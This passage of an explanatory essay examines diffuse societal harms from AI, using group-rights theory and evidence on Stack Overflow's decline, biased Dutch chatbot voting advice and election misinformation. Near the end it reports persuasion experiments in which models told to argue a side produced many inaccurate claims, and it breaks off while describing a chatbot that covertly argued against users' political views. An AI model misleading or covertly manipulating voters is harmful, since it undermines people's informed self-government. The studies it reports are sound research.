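# Harms from AI to society at large: how oversight can represent them when there is no identifiable victim

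## Why oversight misses harms that have no identifiable victim

AI can harm a particular person, for example when a hiring system rejects her because of her skin colour. It can also harm interests that society holds in common, such as reliable shared knowledge, trust in institutions and self-government. A harm to a common interest is diffuse when no particular person can show a distinct injury. Diffuse harms are hard to oversee because complaint procedures, courts and many risk reviews begin with an injured person. Environmental lawyers faced the same problem earlier with polluted air and water, and much of the thinking about diffuse harms from AI borrows from their answers.

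### Three shared goods

Stack Overflow is a public website where programmers ask and answer questions. In March 2014, its busiest month, users posted 207,169 new questions. They posted 109,120 in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and only 969 in September 2026, according to KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026), which takes its figures from the site's public database. The number had almost halved before ChatGPT's release, which many users blame on the site's brusque treatment of beginners, but the fall then steepened. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) cites earlier work by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, which found that questions dropped by about a quarter relative to comparable platforms in the six months after the release. A programmer who asks a chatbot gets an answer in seconds, but nobody else sees it, whereas a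 Stack Overflow thread stayed public, along with any objections and warnings that a solution no longer worked.

Stack Overflow is one small part of the epistemic commons, meaning the shared sources, habits and institutions through which a society finds out what is true. Whether the commons has shrunk is disputed. The company's head of community, quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), replied that developers now reach the same knowledge by other routes, that none of it has vanished, and that they bring harder questions to the site. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) found evidence for the last claim in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*. In a sample of questions about the programming language Python, the share they classified as advanced rose from 15% to 53.8% in the three years after ChatGPT's release, while the share of basic ones fell from about a third to 6.7%.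 But the total number of questions was collapsing, so if these shares held across the whole site, advanced questions would still have fallen from roughly 16,000 a month to about 2,200.

Another good at stake is institutional trust, which is people's reliance on courts, agencies, elections, science and the press. Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams, and in 2021, with the support of the American Civil Liberties Union, he sued for compensation and for changes in how the police use facial recognition (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2022, *A relationship and not a thing*). Williams is an identifiable victim, but residents whom the police never stopped also depend on officers to arrest people on good grounds, and the case gives them a reason to rely on the police less. Trust is worth protecting where it is deserved. If a police force uses a tool that misidentifies people, the public's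 lower trust is accurate, and the policing, rather than the trust, needs fixing. One arrest doesn't show that trust in Detroit's police fell, but many people besides Williams had a stake in the case.

Collective self-government is the ability of a people to form views, decide together and have its decisions take effect. Before the Dutch general election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority compared four chatbots with two established online voting aids. In more than 56% of cases, the chatbots' top recommendation was either the far-right PVV or the green-left alliance GroenLinks-PvdA, whatever the user had asked. For one chatbot the figure was above 80% (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *AP warns*, 2025). Several other parties hardly ever appeared in the advice, even when a voter's positions matched theirs perfectly (University of Amsterdam, *Don't ask AI for election advice*,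 2025). The authority did not think the bias was deliberate, but its vice-chair said that it affected "the integrity of free and fair elections" (The Jakarta Post, *Don't ask AI how to vote, says Dutch watchdog*, 2025). The comparison measured advice, not votes, so it cannot show whether any seats changed hands. The problem is not limited to the Netherlands. A year later, shortly before the American midterm elections, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates.

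### Individual, collective and diffuse harm

Most legal writing on this subject builds on the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha's distinction between individual, collective and societal harm. *Beyond the individual* (Smuha, 2021) defines harm as the wrongful setback of an interest and classifies harms by whose interest is set back. Smuha's example is a facial recognition system that works badly on people of colour. If it leads to discrimination against one man, he suffers an individual harm. If it leads to discrimination against many people, they suffer a collective harm, which is the sum of similar harms to the individual members of a group, who may be strangers with only their skin colour in common. But everyone, whatever their colour and whether or not the system ever scans them, also has an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally. Smuha calls a setback to that interest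 societal harm, which is the same thing as diffuse harm.

Compensating individuals can leave the harm to society in place. If the police paid everyone the system misidentified, they would repair much of the individual and collective harm, but the city would still have a police force that misidentifies residents of colour more often than others. Smuha makes the same point about courts, whose integrity matters even to people who never go to one. Theorists of group rights disagree about whether such an interest belongs to society itself or to its members jointly.

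The word "wrongful" in her definition suits biased policing well enough, but it suits the case of Stack Overflow much less well. A programmer who prefers a quick answer from a chatbot wrongs nobody, and it is not obvious that the chatbot's maker does either. A regulator who requires a wrongdoer will therefore exclude some diffuse harms before even considering whether they have a victim.

### Why individual remedies fall short

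Williams's lawsuit is an attempt to protect the shared interest by protecting an individual one. Smuha gives three reasons why individuals will often not protect the shared interest in this way.

People may not know that anything has gone wrong, which she calls the knowledge gap problem. AI systems and the ways organisations use them are opaque, so a person may not notice the harm or be able to prove what caused it. A Dutch voter who asked a chatbot for advice saw only one answer, which may have seemed plausible. The skew became visible only when the authority asked several chatbots many questions and compared the results with those of the voting aids.

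Even people who know that an AI system has harmed them may find the loss too small to pursue. This is the threshold problem. Suppose that a system costs ten million people €0.50 each, and that bringing a claim costs €5,000. Together they lose €5 million, but each person would have to spend ten thousand times their own loss to recover it, so nobody claims.

The third reason is that people consent. Someone who agrees to hand over her data in exchange for a service seems to waive the right that she, or somebody acting for her, might have invoked. But a political campaign can use what it learns from her data to target other people, who did not consent. Smuha calls this the egocentrism problem. The label is usually too harsh, because the user may be unaware of the wider effect and the exchange may be a good one for her.

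Diffuse harms are also hard to trace to a cause, because they tend to appear long after a system comes into use and leave nothing as visible as an oil slick. Many are also accumulative, meaning that they appear only when many acts, each harmless or nearly so, add up. "Accumulative" describes how a harm comes about, while "collective" and "diffuse" describe who bears it, so an accumulative harm can still have an identifiable victim, such as a child who gets asthma from the smoke of a thousand chimneys. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 86 academic papers on large-scale risks from AI and concluded that such risks rarely have a single source and tend to build up gradually. The review records how academics describe these risks and does not test whether the descriptions are right, but Stack Overflow fits the pattern, since no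 single question put to a chatbot damaged the site.

When many people and organisations contribute to a harm, each can blame the others. Smuha finds this problem of "many hands" at three levels. Components from different suppliers interact inside one AI system, several people inside one organisation shape how it uses the system, and many organisations use similar systems at once. The contributors to Stack Overflow's decline would include several AI companies, a great many programmers, and the moderators who were closing beginners' questions years before ChatGPT. It is hard to choose a defendant among them, and harder to determine how much of the damage each one caused.

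### What adding up the losses leaves out

The standard remedy for the threshold problem is to pool claims. In the invented example, one lawsuit on behalf of all ten million people could recover the €5 million at a reasonable cost, and US class actions exist for such situations. Pooling works there because the €5 million is a collective harm, meaning a sum of private losses. It doesn't help when a harm involves no private losses.

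One harm that seems to have no identifiable victim is a narrowing of natural science. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) examined 41.3 million research papers and used a language model to identify the roughly 311,000 that used AI methods. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as other scientists, received 4.84 times as many citations, and came to lead research projects 1.37 years earlier. To measure breadth, Hao and colleagues mapped the papers as points in a mathematical space, with similar subjects close together, and compared the "diameter" of samples of papers. The diameter was 4.63% smaller for AI papers, apparently because AI work concentrates where data are plentiful. Scientists also engaged with one another 22% less in the follow-up to AI papers.

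Adding up the effects on the scientists who adopted AI would show a large gain. Any loss consists of questions that nobody took up, which leaves no identifiable person to complain. AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, and the 4.63% is a difference between them and other papers, so it does not mean that science as a whole has narrowed by that much. Most of the methods also predate chatbots, and *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) judges the wider evidence on AI and scientific creativity to be mixed. A narrower field may also be more productive for a time. Still, the example shows that private gain and public loss can occur together, so summing individual complaints is not a reliable way to detect diffuse harm.

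Kallel and El Louadi explain how this can come about, in a simplified version of an economic model by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar. When a doctor works through a difficult diagnosis, her effort helps her patient and also adds a little to what medicine knows. Let $G$ be the stock of general knowledge, $e$ the average effort that people put into working things out, $\lambda$ the rate at which effort adds to the stock, and $\delta$ the fraction of the stock that decays in each period. Next period's stock is then

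$$G' = (1-\delta)G + \lambda e$$

and it holds steady when $G = \lambda e/\delta$. An accurate AI system gives the doctor her answer without the effort, so $e$ falls. If it settles a quarter lower, then with $\lambda$ and $\delta$ unchanged the stock of knowledge eventually settles a quarter lower too, although every doctor who consulted the system had a good reason to. How far effort actually falls is the crucial quantity, and the original model does not estimate it. Kallel and El Louadi also note that people may put the time they save into harder problems that enrich public knowledge, or may carry on the same reasoning in private chats and company wikis, where nobody can count it.

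### Where the demand for a victim enters

An oversight process is any procedure in which someone with authority reviews an AI system or its maker, such as a risk assessment, audit, complaint, investigation or court case. Building on Mark Bovens's work on accountability in organisations, Metcalf and colleagues describe it as a relationship in which a developer has to explain and justify its conduct to a regulator, who can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences. Metcalf and colleagues add the public as a necessary third party, because a regulator who deals only with developers tends to drift towards their priorities. The public must therefore be able to make demands on the regulator, and oversight of diffuse harms tends to fail at this step.

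Complaint procedures are the most familiar way to bring a harm to an overseer's attention. Those based on individual rights, as in European data protection law, are designed for the person whose right is at stake, and Smuha observes that a third party often cannot invoke the right on that person's behalf. A complaint form of this kind has space only for what happened to the complainant. A Dutch voter could use it to report one bad recommendation, which would look trivial, but not the pattern across the electorate.

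Incident reporting appears more open, since nobody has to sue or even complain, but much depends on what counts as an incident. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) refers broadly to unwanted, dangerous or damaging output, but its examples are events with material harm to life, physical property or financial interests, and a slow loss of public knowledge is not an event. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, acknowledges that its count probably understates slowly accumulating harms, such as dependency and subtle persuasion, because they rarely produce anything discrete to report. The databases behind such studies rely heavily on news stories, and according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), those who monitor AI harms work from raw counts, without standard definitions or any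 adjustment for how widely people use a system. A low count of diffuse harms in these databases is therefore weak evidence that such harms are rare.

Courts are the most explicit in requiring an identifiable victim. Federal courts in the United States hear only plaintiffs who can show an injury in fact, meaning a harm that is concrete, particular and actual or imminent. Metcalf and colleagues point out that Williams could challenge the facial recognition system in the Detroit case only because the police had injured him personally, even though the bias of such a system originates in its training data, and so in a history that involves a great many people.

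Risk assessment can be an exception. The EU's AI Act defines the "systemic risk" of the most capable general-purpose models to include negative effects on "the society as a whole", so a reviewer applying that definition does not need to identify a victim first. But someone still has to bring the harm to the reviewer's attention and press the matter if the reviewer does nothing.

Lawmakers have reason to require a victim, because an injured person supplies facts, has a motive to see the case through, and gives the authority something definite to put right. A process that drops the requirement needs other ways to serve these functions. Smuha draws on environmental law to propose public impact assessments, independent monitoring, and rights to information, participation and access to courts that do not depend on personal injury. Three older bodies of thought address different parts of the problem.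 Theories of group rights address whose interest has suffered when no particular individual's has. The law of environmental standing addresses who may bring a matter before a court or other body on behalf of that interest and have it decided. The public trust doctrine, under which the state holds certain resources in trust for the public and must protect them, addresses who has to act even if nobody complains.

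## Saying whose interest is harmed: group rights and shared goods

An overseer reviewing a diffuse harm first has to state what interest is at stake and who holds it. This is easy for an individual harm. Robert Williams, for example, had an interest in his liberty, which the Detroit police took from him. It is harder for a complaint about damage to "democracy" or "trust", because a reviewer cannot tell from those words alone what would count as damage, or whether anyone could accept it on everybody's behalf. Philosophers developed much of the vocabulary for describing such interests while arguing about minority languages, indigenous peoples and polluted air, and most of it also applies to harms from AI.

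### Public and accumulative harm

Smuha takes her definition of harm from the American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg. Feinberg wrote that an earthquake can defeat a person's interests, but only human beings can "invade" them, and the law usually counts only an invaded interest as a harm. The interest need not be private. Feinberg (1987) observed that liberals who oppose using the criminal law to enforce morality for its own sake still accept its use to prevent public harms as well as private ones.

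Losing a shared good is not always a harm, since people may have had no claim to it. Feinberg, in *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, counted the loss as a harm when people need the good, as they need security, medical care and education. He also thought it plausible that a whole country, including future generations and people with no present desire for culture or nature, needs big libraries, museums and national parks, because it would eventually manage badly without them. This test suits diffuse harms from AI if the overseer applies it to the need itself rather than to one means of meeting it. For example, a country needs some public way of finding out what is true, but it may not need Stack Overflow.

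Feinberg (1978), in *The Interest in Liberty on the Scales*, distinguished accumulative harm from aggregative and competitive harm. Accumulative harm, as from car exhaust, begins only once the acts together pass a threshold. Aggregative harm comes from activities such as drinking, where most instances do society no harm but a blanket permission raises the total. Competitive harm falls on the losers of a structured contest. The company that runs Stack Overflow has lost visitors to rivals, which is a competitive harm and outside the remit of someone who oversees shared knowledge. Programmers who can no longer find a public answer bear an accumulative harm. An overseer who hears mainly from the company could easily mistake its commercial loss for the harm to programmers.

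Accumulative harms often lack a wrongdoer, a problem Feinberg faced when he considered pollution. Driving a car or refining copper is not inherently wrong, so he made wrongfulness depend on the rules an agency uses to issue permits. If he is right, somebody has to describe the interest and set a limit before exceeding that limit can be wrong, so an overseer of accumulative harms cannot wait for a wrongdoer before asking what interest was harmed.

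### Raz's three conditions

Having an interest is not the same as having a right. According to the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, somebody has a right when an aspect of their well-being is a sufficient reason for placing someone else under a duty. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) he extended the idea to groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights* quotes his three conditions for a collective right, which amount to the following:

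1. Some aspect of the interest of human beings justifies placing one or more persons under a duty.
2. The interests belong to individuals in their capacity as group members, and their object is a public good. What the group has a right to is this good, and the reason is that it serves those interests.
3. No single member's interest in the public good would be enough, on its own, to justify placing another person under a duty.

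The encyclopedia's example is a city with dangerous traffic. One pedestrian's interest in walking safely cannot oblige the city to build a network of walkways, but the interests of all its pedestrians together might. Let $v_i$ be the weight of pedestrian $i$'s interest and $c$ the weight of the reasons against imposing the duty, such as its cost. The pedestrians then have a collective right if

$$v_i < c \ \text{ for every } i, \qquad \text{and} \qquad v_1 + v_2 + \dots + v_n \ge c$$

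This is a simplification, and some theorists deny that interests add up in this way. But it fits Raz's view that a group's size affects both whether it has a right and how much weight the right has.

Reliable knowledge, deserved trust and self-government all serve obvious human interests, so the first condition depends on whether anyone can reasonably bear a duty. Deserved trust meets it, because a police force can owe residents a duty to make arrests on good grounds. Self-government also meets it, and the two United Nations human rights covenants of 1966 recognise a right of all peoples to self-determination, although recognition in a treaty does not establish that a right is morally sound. The condition is harder to meet for the epistemic commons, because nobody could owe the world a duty to post programming questions. AI developers more plausibly have a duty to help maintain the public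 sources on which their models draw, but somebody would have to define that duty, and it is an open question whether the combined interests of readers outweigh the burden on developers.

The second condition requires a public good, which economists define as one that everyone in the group can use without leaving less for the others. Self-government is again the clearest case, since everybody in the Netherlands lives under the same parliament. Knowledge is only partly public. A million programmers can read an answer without using it up, but storing, checking and documenting knowledge uses up people's time and money. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) explains this, drawing on the economist Elinor Ostrom's work on shared resources. A volunteer who spends an hour correcting one answer on Stack Overflow cannot spend it on another. A description of the epistemic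 commons should therefore include its upkeep as well as its contents.

Institutional trust fits the second condition badly. Trust is an attitude, and each resident of Detroit has her own. The good they might share is a police force that deserves their trust, but a force can be reliable for some residents and unreliable for others. If its facial recognition works badly on people of colour, a finding that "Detroit" has lost this good would hide the fact that those residents never fully had it.

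The third condition separates a collective right from an individual one. Williams's interest in not going to jail for somebody else's crime was strong enough on its own to give the police a duty, so he had an individual right and could sue. A collective right must cover something that no resident could demand alone, perhaps regular testing of the system on everybody's behalf. Similarly, a Dutch citizen has an individual right to vote, but her interest alone would hardly oblige a company to test its chatbot against every party's programme. One programmer's interest in a public website is weaker still. An interest strong enough to fail this condition may be easier to protect, because the person who holds it can use an ordinary complaint procedure.

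### Goods that people can only enjoy together

The legal philosopher Denise Réaume objected that people do not have a group right to something just because it is a public good. Clean air is a standard example of a public good, but each person breathes it separately, and an industrialist who pollutes it may violate the right of every individual in the neighbourhood. She proposed that group rights are rights to "participatory" goods, which a person can enjoy only if others enjoy them too. Jeremy Waldron, another legal philosopher, writes of "communal" goods. Examples include friendship, a team game and a convivial party. Charles Taylor uses the term "irreducibly social goods" for goods whose value does not break down into separate benefits for separate people, and other theorists have used this concept to reach Réaume's conclusion.

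Shared knowledge is partly a good that each person can benefit from separately, like clean air, and partly one that people can only enjoy together, like a party. A programmer who finds working code benefits from it whether or not anyone else does. But people who argue about a law also need to know that others have access to the same facts and can check them, and they can only have that assurance together. Giving every citizen an accurate private chatbot would supply the code but not that assurance. Self-government is entirely a good that people can only enjoy together. Trustworthy courts mostly benefit people separately, although part of their value depends on other people taking their disputes to court too.

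The distinction affects what an overseer can reasonably ask for. Réaume did not think a linguistic minority could force reluctant people to speak its language. That would be too heavy a burden, and some participatory goods lose their value when people take part unwillingly. The rights she had in mind bind outsiders, who must not interfere with the shared good and may have to provide arrangements that help the group keep it. An overseer who followed her would let programmers ask a chatbot whatever they liked, but would check whether the chatbot's maker had made it harder to keep a public alternative going.

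Her proposal has gaps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that groups may also have rights to goods that are not participatory, such as coastal defences. The philosopher James Morauta argued that a single individual could logically have a right to a participatory good, such as a right that others speak his language with him. Peter Jones, a political philosopher, argues that this seems odd because it conflicts with equality. If only one citizen had a right that the nation govern itself, the rest would live in a self-governing country only because he was entitled to it, and he would have a right over their lives that they lacked themselves. An overseer who follows this reasoning would not treat a complaint about self-government as belonging to whoever brings it, however expert or well funded they are.

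### Whose right it is

Jones also drew the distinction that matters most for deciding who may speak. On the corporate conception, the group holds its right as a single body, as a football club does. On the collective conception, the members hold the right jointly, so it is "their" right rather than "its" right. A collective right has little to do with collective harm, which is a sum of similar private losses. In *Group rights and shared interests*, the philosopher Adina Preda (2013) compares joint holding to lifting a heavy piece of furniture, where each person's effort is necessary and only together are they strong enough. She then argues against the idea.

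When a group holds a right as a single body, someone has to act for it, and the group's own rules determine who. A club's committee can speak for the club and, if the rules allow, give up the club's claim even though some members object. Critics worry that once the group has standing of its own, its members' individual wishes do not count at all on that matter.

Under the collective conception, nobody has this power just by holding an office. The interests that support the right belong to the members, so a speaker must be able to connect what she says to their interests. Theories of representation try to describe how she can do this. The right is also much harder to waive. A Dutch voter who accepts a chatbot's terms of use can waive her own claims, but not her neighbours' interest in the same election. At least in theory, this answers what Smuha calls the egocentrism problem, because one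 person's consent no longer waives everyone's claim.

However, Jones argued that members of a group cannot hold a joint right against the whole membership, since each of them would then hold a right against herself. If everyone shares the right to a healthy epistemic commons, it is hard to see how that right could bind everyone who uses a chatbot. It could more easily bind a company or a public authority, which is a legal body separate from the individuals who share the right. For accumulative harms, this is a reason to place duties on developers and agencies instead of millions of users.

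The collective conception also has a problem with changes in membership. A set of joint holders becomes a different set whenever somebody dies or turns eighteen, whereas a club remains the same club when its members change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this may matter little in practice if the members' interests stay reasonably continuous. That seems right for the reliability of elections, which next year's voters will need as much as this year's voters do.

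Treating society as a corporate body would solve the problem of time, but the state would then be the most obvious holder of the right. In Detroit, the police used the facial recognition system. A public authority that held the residents' right could waive it in favour of another public authority, such as the police, or in favour of itself. The collective conception is therefore the safer starting point for most diffuse harms. An overseer can still use the corporate conception where an organised body has an interest of its own, such as a university's interest in its reputation for honest degrees.

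### Objections to shared interests

Many philosophers hold that only individuals ultimately matter. Michael Hartney argued that groups have value only through what they contribute to individual lives, and concluded that there can be no moral group rights. Jan Narveson added that only individuals can literally have values or make decisions. The collective conception is compatible with nearly all of this. On this conception, many individuals together have a claim that none of them has separately, which doesn't require society to have feelings or a life of its own.

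Preda thinks this reply fails, whether sharing an interest makes it weightier or merely adds more interests of the same weight. She finds the first possibility mysterious, and compares people who share an interest to an orchestra in which everyone plays the same note, which only makes the note louder. If the interests merely add up, they may justify a duty, but then the duty comes before the right, whereas Raz wanted rights to ground duties. She also doubts that the group would hold any resulting right, because the beneficiaries are individuals who could each hold it. On her view, a genuine group right needs an interest that belongs irreducibly to the group, and so needs the corporate conception.

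Some theorists welcome that conclusion. Miodrag Jovanović holds that national, ethnic and religious groups can have value independently of what they do for their members. Seymour (2025), in *Individual and Collective Rights*, complains that moral individualism serves as "a religious principle" in the arguments of Raz and Jones, and prefers the corporate view of peoples that he finds in John Rawls. Smuha's description of a societal interest as going "over and above the sum of individual interests" suggests a similar view. But she may mean only that individuals have this interest, even though it is not a sum of their private losses.

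An overseer need not settle this argument. Preda accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that many small interests can together justify a duty, and disputes only whether a group right follows. Raz himself held in *Right‐Based Moralities* that some fundamental moral duties do not derive from rights. Kernohan (1995) goes further in *Rights against Polluters*, arguing that the leading theories of rights, including Raz's, cannot justify protecting people from harms that are both public and accumulative, and that pollution rules should instead aim to prevent harm to people's interests.

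If nobody holds a right, the duty is owed to nobody in particular, so enforcing it depends on a willing official rather than on a complaint from the person to whom it is owed. However, nobody can waive such a duty by clicking "I agree". Identifying an interest and a duty will usually be enough for a risk assessment, because the reviewer already has authority to act. The question of who holds the right is harder to avoid in a complaint or a lawsuit, which needs a claimant.

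Another objection is that society isn't the kind of group that can hold rights. The philosopher Peter French contrasted organisations, which have rules and decision procedures, with aggregates such as the people waiting at a bus stop. Under theories that tie rights to the power to choose, only organised groups can hold them. Theories that tie rights to interests also allow unorganised groups to hold them, so the pedestrians in the traffic example need nothing in common except their need for walkways. This makes it easy for whoever defines the group to set its boundary to suit themselves. Critics point out that naming a group as a right-holder may be what makes it a group, and software can now assemble groups whose members don't know that they belong to them. The overseer should therefore choose the population by asking who depends on the good, and record the reasons.

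The most serious danger is that officials will turn a shared interest against dissenters. Patrick Devlin, a British judge, argued in the 1960s that a shared morality holds a community together, so society may use the criminal law to suppress vice just as it suppresses subversion. Feinberg classed this as an argument from public harm, which means the idea of harm to society has already been used to defend punishing private conduct that injured nobody. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that a society may need some shared morality without needing the one it happens to have. Likewise, a country needs courts and agencies that people can rely on, but it does not need people to keep trusting a particular agency after learning how it behaves. A minister who reported an accurate exposé of a police algorithm as a "harm to public trust" would be making the same mistake as Devlin.

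Theorists of group rights have proposed several safeguards. Will Kymlicka, a political philosopher sympathetic to minority cultures, is reluctant to let groups restrict their own members and prefers rights that protect groups from outsiders. Dwight Newman requires that any claim a group makes on its members serve those members' interests. Feinberg's reply to Devlin adds a test of whether someone changes a society's beliefs legitimately, by argument, persuasion and example, or illegitimately, by force or fraud. An overseer can apply this test to AI. If a chatbot changes voters' minds with good arguments, it has not set back self-government, even if one party gains a great deal. It may have done so if it misreports what the parties stand for, even if no party gains.

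### When most people prefer the product

All these theories have difficulty with cases where the people who share a good prefer the product that damages it. Suppose a town of 100,000 people has a newspaper that costs €1 million a year to run, funded by 10,000 subscribers who pay €100 each. The newspaper's reporter is the only journalist who attends council meetings. A company then offers a free chatbot that summarises the local news, much of it from the newspaper, and 80,000 residents use the chatbot and say they prefer it. When 4,000 subscribers cancel, the other 6,000 would have to pay about €167 each, so more of them leave. Eventually the newspaper closes, and the chatbot has no more council news to summarise.

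Feinberg described the same spiral in a town that charges only the users of its park. The richest residents have their own gardens and opt out, the fee rises for the rest, and more of them drop out until the park becomes very expensive or closes. He also considered cases in which every member of a group wants a good, but it is in nobody's interest to contribute unless everyone has to. If the residents who chose the chatbot over the newspaper are in that position, they never preferred a council that goes unreported, and no single subscription would have saved the reporting. Their individual choices are then weak evidence of what they would accept as a town, and a small tax to pay for a reporter might suit nearly all of them. *Climate Change, Collective Harm and Legitimate Coercion* discusses a similar situation and defends a version of the harm principle for damage that predictably results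 when many individual acts add up.

The case is harder if the 80,000 know that the reporting will disappear and still prefer the chatbot. Feinberg's test depends on what people need, not on what they currently want, so their interests could still be set back. Raz's theory also concerns well-being, and people who find council meetings dull still have an interest in knowing how the council spends their taxes. But they also have an interest in the chatbot's convenience, which counts against a duty that would take the chatbot away. If most residents had no stake in the reporting, the interests of the remaining 20,000 might be too small to support a duty, in which case the right would lapse without anyone having waived it.

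On the corporate conception, the council could vote to waive the town's claim. That is worrying, because the reporter was watching the council. Self-government also differs from most goods that a majority might trade away. Residents who regret a parking scheme can vote to reverse it, but without reporting they may never learn that they have something to regret. A majority's preference therefore doesn't show that the shared good is undamaged, though it does matter in choosing a remedy. An unelected regulator would have weak grounds for banning a product that 80% of the town wants. It would have better grounds for asking the company or the town to pay for reporting by other means, since residents would be free to ignore the reporting.

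### A model statement of interest

A statement of interest should name the good, the population that shares it, the function it serves and what counts as a setback. Naming the function helps keep an overseer from protecting an institution for its own sake. If Stack Overflow's function is to let programmers find and correct answers in public, and another open site does that equally well, the commons has suffered no setback, even if Stack Overflow receives few questions. The description of a setback should include a comparison, either with the past or with what would have happened otherwise. The choice of comparison can change whether there was a setback, because questions on Stack Overflow were already falling before ChatGPT. The statement should also list changes that do not count as setbacks, so that nobody can use it against critics or the losing side of an argument.

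For the chatbots that the Dutch data protection authority tested in 2025, a statement could read as follows:

> The shared good is voters' ability to find out which parties are closest to their own views. Everyone entitled to vote in Dutch parliamentary elections holds this interest jointly, including people who never use a chatbot. It serves collective self-government, because an election can carry out voters' wishes only if voters can match those wishes to parties. This interest is set back when a widely used source of voting advice steers people towards or away from parties for reasons unrelated to the views they have expressed, and does so more than established voting aids do. Nobody needs to show that a seat changed hands. It is not a setback if voters change their minds after hearing an accurate argument, if a party loses support, or if people criticise the electoral system. A user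 who accepts a chatbot's terms of use does not waive other voters' interest.

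## Showing that the harm is real and who contributes to it

With the model statement for Dutch voters, an overseer can measure whether a widely used chatbot steers people towards parties for reasons unrelated to their views. No voter can testify to this, because each saw only their own conversation. The evidence has to come from tests and statistics on the chatbot's output, how many people see it and how it affects them. The Dutch data protection authority measured the output, which showed that the advice was skewed, but not how many voters received it or changed their minds.

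Shared goods are hard to measure directly, so overseers track indicators, such as the share of wrong answers a chatbot gives or the number of questions people post in public. An indicator means little without a baseline, which may be an earlier period, a group that did not use the system, or an estimate of what would have happened without it.

### What chatbots tell voters

Output is the easiest of these to measure, because testers can question a chatbot without finding any voters. Before the November 2026 US midterm elections, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test that collected 151,872 answers to common voter questions from seven AI products. Gardner's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* reports that in an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics contained an outdated or inaccurate fact,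 and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline or skip a required step. On these questions, one in three of the answers from Anthropic's Claude was wrong or outdated, compared with one in ten from ChatGPT. The testers also asked four questions in Spanish in three states. For voting questions, 32% of the Spanish replies were a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. An overall average would have hidden this difference.

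Other tests produced very different numbers. States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* (2026) reports error rates of 8.2% for ChatGPT and 6.9% for Google's AI in late 2025, and no verifiable errors for either in early 2026. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) describes a study that found nearly a third of answers about voting were incomplete or outdated. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (2026), Schaul and Duncan had six chatbots write more than 3,000 guides for addresses across the United States. The chatbots failed to say which congressional district the address was in 48% of the time.

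Much of this disagreement is about what to count. The States United Democracy Center counted false statements and noted separately that accurate answers were often incomplete, while Nix's figure includes incomplete answers. As *Polistemics* (2026) points out, no standardised audit exists for political information from chatbots, so an overseer has to fix the questions and the definition of an error in advance, and repeat the same test over time. The tester should also use the version the public uses. Anthropic responded to the nonprofit's results by saying that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the ordinary website (McQue).

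### How many people see the answers

The best exposure figures come from the companies. For *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), Anthropic analysed 250,000 conversations from one week and found that 0.51% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting. In about 0.01%, the user asked whom or what to vote for. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) puts the share concerning elections or voting on Election Day above 5%, so the earlier week would have been a poor guide to the day that mattered most. Surveys give much higher figures because they count people instead of conversations. Schaul and Duncan cite one in which two in five Americans said they had used AI to look up election information.

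Percentages of conversations are of limited use to an overseer who doesn't know the totals. Suppose a chatbot answers a million questions about voting logistics and 5.9% of the answers could mislead. That is 59,000 potentially harmful answers, though some voters will have checked elsewhere. With only ten thousand questions, it would be 590. Outsiders can estimate the error rate, but only the company can count the questions, so an overseer should ask it for totals by topic, language and date, and for a dated record of changes to the chatbot's instructions.

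### Whether chatbots change people's minds

Exposure to skewed advice matters more if it changes what people think. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments on this. The researchers paid 76,977 British adults to discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. The conversations covered 707 issues, and the researchers told the model which side to argue for. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. On average, they moved 9.4 points further towards the model's side than a control group did. For one OpenAI model, GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later.

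Giving the model personal information about the participant made it less than half a point more persuasive. Telling it to supply plenty of facts and evidence had a much larger effect, making it 27% more persuasive than a plain instruction to persuade. But the extra facts were often wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues assessed 466,769 claims. For a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, they rated 62% of claims accurate under the fact-heavy instruction, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combination of model and instructions, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate.

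It isn't clear that the falsehoods contributed to the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it became no more persuasive, but its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test. Changing people's minds with sound arguments does not harm self-government, so an overseer needs to examine accuracy as well as persuasion.

These conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and few people argue with a chatbot about politics for that long unless they are paid to. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tried to reproduce ordinary use by building their own chatbot service and recruiting registered voters in three American states to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 of the voters into groups. For some participants,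 the chatbot covertly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.

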